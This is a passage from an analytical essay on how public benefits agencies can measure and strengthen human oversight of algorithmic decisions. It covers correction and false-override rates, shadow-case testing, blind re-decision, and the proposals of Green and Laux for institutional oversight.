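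In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. A housing office could teach caseworkers to look for typical weaknesses too, for instance by checking the payslip whenever a flagged income is from June.

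Training that exposes people directly to a system's failures can reduce automation bias, according to research cited by the EDPS. The EDPS also wants training to cover how to respond to common failures and whether wrongful holds or missed overpayments matter more. Green doubts that training is enough, because judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide for public benefits agencies, concludes that existing research does not establish which oversight techniques suit benefits work or what training reviewers need. An agency can use the laboratory results to choose what to try, but it has to test the measures on its own staff and claims.

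### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but as in Poland's job centres, it proves little on its own. Both offices in the table use a system that is correct on 90 percent of claims, and both override it in 7.5 percent of cases.

| Per 1,000 claims | Office A (c = 0.3, h = 0.05) | Office B (c = 0.75, h = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 30 | 75 |
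| Right outputs spoiled | 45 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 75 | 75 |
| Errors the caseworkers left in place | 70 | 25 |
| Final accuracy | 88.5% | 97.5% |

Review lowers accuracy by 1.5 points in office A and raises it by 7.5 points in office B. A minister who sees only the total number of overrides cannot see this difference. If she set a target for overrides, office A could meet it by overturning more correct decisions.

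### Testing officials with known errors

To measure the correction rate directly, an agency has to give officials cases for which it already knows the right answer. It could start with closed files and have experienced staff establish the correct decision in each, with all the documents, plenty of time and no access to the system's score. The agency would then remove the names and attach recommendations, most of them correct and some containing errors of kinds the system has made before.

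Caseworkers can handle these files in a practice session or as shadow cases, which appear in the normal queue but have no effect outside the test. They will probably try harder in a practice session. Shadow cases are closer to ordinary work, as long as staff know the agency uses them but don't know which cases they are.

Suppose a test contains 50 wrong recommendations and the caseworkers catch 15. That is a correction rate of 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way:

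1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.13

The true rate could plausibly be from 17 to 43 percent. The agency would need 200 errors in the test to halve this margin. The margin is wider if only a few caseworkers took the test, because the result then depends heavily on who they were. If ten caseworkers saw five errors each, managers could learn almost nothing about any one of them from the test, so they should not use it to reward or punish individuals.

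The test also has to measure false overrides. If it includes 450 right recommendations and the caseworkers wrongly change 5 percent of them, the margin of error on that rate is about two points. For a system that is 90 percent accurate, review would then lower accuracy by an estimated 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so even 500 test cases would not show whether the caseworkers help or harm. About 1,100 cases with the same mix would be enough to detect a loss of that size. An office with 40 caseworkers could complete these in 28 working days if each handled one shadow case a day.

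If 10% of the recommendations in a test are wrong but only 1% are wrong in real use, the test will probably overestimate how well officials catch errors, because people watch less closely when errors are rare. At the real rate, a test would need 5,000 cases to include 50 errors.

Airport security spreads such tests over time with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS offers as a model. The system adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, and the screener immediately learns whether she caught them. The EDPS says this keeps screeners attentive but gives no figure for the improvement. Caseworkers might benefit even more from the feedback, since they seldom find out whether their decisions were right.

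### Blind re-decision and an ethical limit

Planted errors test only for mistakes the agency already knows about. To find others, it can have a second official decide a sample of real cases without seeing the system's output or the first official's decision.

In the example with 1,000 claims, the agency could re-decide all 75 overrides and a random 200 of the 925 claims in which caseworkers agreed with the system. If the second decisions were reliable, they would confirm 30 overrides in office A and all 75 in office B. The 200 agreed claims would contain about 15 errors in office A and five in office B. For yes-or-no decisions, review helps on balance only if more than half of the overrides are right, so the agency can test this from the overrides alone. It needs the agreed claims to estimate how many errors caseworkers miss.

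The second official can be wrong too. If both officials rely on a register that lists the wrong income for a claimant, they will agree on the wrong answer. In some cases, the agency should therefore ask the claimant or her employer to confirm it. For decisions that involve discretion, two people should re-decide each case separately. If they disagree with each other in 15 percent of cases, a similar rate of disagreement with the first official does not prove that the first official made mistakes.

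The EDPS points out that reviewing samples after the fact comes too late to prevent harm, and that people outside the sample may never learn of errors in their cases. It wants samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

The agency must never plant errors in live claims. If a caseworker missed a false "hold payment" recommendation in a real tenant's file, the tenant could lose her rent money. Test files need to be separate copies, and the software should block any letter or payment that results from them. If a caseworker finds a real mistake in a copied file, the agency should reopen the original case.

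### Green's institutional oversight

Green would require evidence that oversight works before an agency may use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. None of the policies in his 2022 survey required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment. He proposes a two-stage system of "institutional oversight" to replace human oversight as the main safeguard.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. It has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights that greater accuracy could not fix. It then has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous and transparent tests show the algorithm to be trustworthy. If little discretion is needed and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green accepts mostly or wholly automated decisions. If much discretion is needed and the algorithm is untrustworthy,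 he wants people to decide without it. In the two mixed cases, he wants people to decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

If officials will work with the algorithm, the report must also include evidence that they can oversee it. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on lay people to find problems and possible remedies, then running laboratory tests with practitioners. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that it will improve decisions and that people can do the oversight expected of them. The agency must also plan to monitor officials afterwards, because how they use an algorithm can change over time.

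This order makes sense, but a laboratory test can leave out the conditions that make review a formality. A Polish job counsellor might have challenged many profiles in a laboratory, without a queue of more than 200 clients or a manager who prohibited overrides. Running shadow cases in the actual office, under the normal workload, would be a better final test.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency can use the algorithm. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology's proposed uses, effects and governance. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and votes on whether to allow the technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed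 rule, takes comments from the public and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts often review whether the agency has done so.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux supports Green's demand for a written justification and for experiments, and adds safeguards against the overseers themselves. He borrows the idea of "institutionalised distrust" from Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies win trust by assuming that office-holders may fail or abuse their power. Elections, courts and divided powers protect citizens who take the risk of trusting office-holders.

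Laux derives six principles for AI oversight. Besides justification, he wants auditors to rotate so that they do not become too close to the firms that hire them. Several people should share important decisions. Each oversight body should have a limited remit, people should be able to challenge its work in court, and the public should learn how oversight operates and performed in tests. In the housing office, an outside auditor could run the shadow cases and publish the correction rate, and the city could change its auditor every few years.

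The principles can conflict. Frequent rotation replaces auditors just as they have learned how the system fails, so Laux suggests combining it with a minimum standard of competence. He also warns that written justifications can create a false sense of certainty. An agency can measure whether a caseworker misread a payslip, but testing whether she treated people fairly requires a definition of fairness that others may reject.

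### Cost, delay and weak participation

The most practical objection to these proposals is the staff time they require. A test of 1,100 cases at 11.5 minutes each takes about 30 working days of one caseworker's time, plus the work of preparing the files. A small town may not be able to spare that. But errors also take staff time to correct, and Michigan's agency had to review more than 60,000 fraud findings after its system issued them. Towns that buy the same software could share the test files, though each would still need a smaller test of its own because workloads and managers differ.

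Delay is a more serious problem if the system is good. If it would prevent 50 wrongful holds a month, six months of hearings would leave 300 people wrongly without payments for a time. The agency can shorten the delay by running the system in the background on real claims, with no effect on decisions, while the council considers the report. Green also limits his procedure to uses with stakes above a certain threshold, so a tool that sorts incoming mail would not have to go through it. However, the agency would have to repeat its tests after a major update, because the council's approval would otherwise apply to a version no longer in use.

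Public participation may also be weak. A tenant with two jobs is unlikely to attend a council meeting about software, while the vendor can send a lawyer. Officials can collect hundreds of comments and change nothing. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want current benefit recipients to have a meaningful say in whether an agency adopts a system, and in its design, use and oversight. An agency could recruit recipients and pay them for their time. A majority could still approve a system that mainly harms a minority, so public approval cannot replace red lines and access to the courts.

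The full procedure is still burdensome despite these replies, and it would be excessive for a low-stakes tool. But a month of testing is a modest requirement for a system that can stop someone's income.

### When an agency should not deploy

Some uses of AI are unacceptable however well officials review the output. Green's example is facial recognition in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Police used the system almost exclusively on Black suspects. Green argues that no human oversight could make this use appropriate and that only a ban would end the harm.

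For uses that cross no red line, an agency should compare the decisions officials make with the system to those the same officials make without it, because the alternative is rarely a perfect process. It should count wrongful holds separately from overpayments. If the system does not improve decisions, judged by a standard set in advance, the agency should not use it for those decisions. Nor should the agency use it for them if the case for deployment depends on officials catching the system's errors and a test shows that they catch too few, or if the agency cannot test the officials.

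If the reviewers fail the test and the system alone does better than officials do with or without it, the agency could seek legal authority to automate decisions that need little discretion, such as checking a date of birth. It could then move the reviewers to appeals and random checks. It should not automate decisions about whether a child is at risk. If neither the system nor the review is good enough for those decisions, officials should make them without the score.
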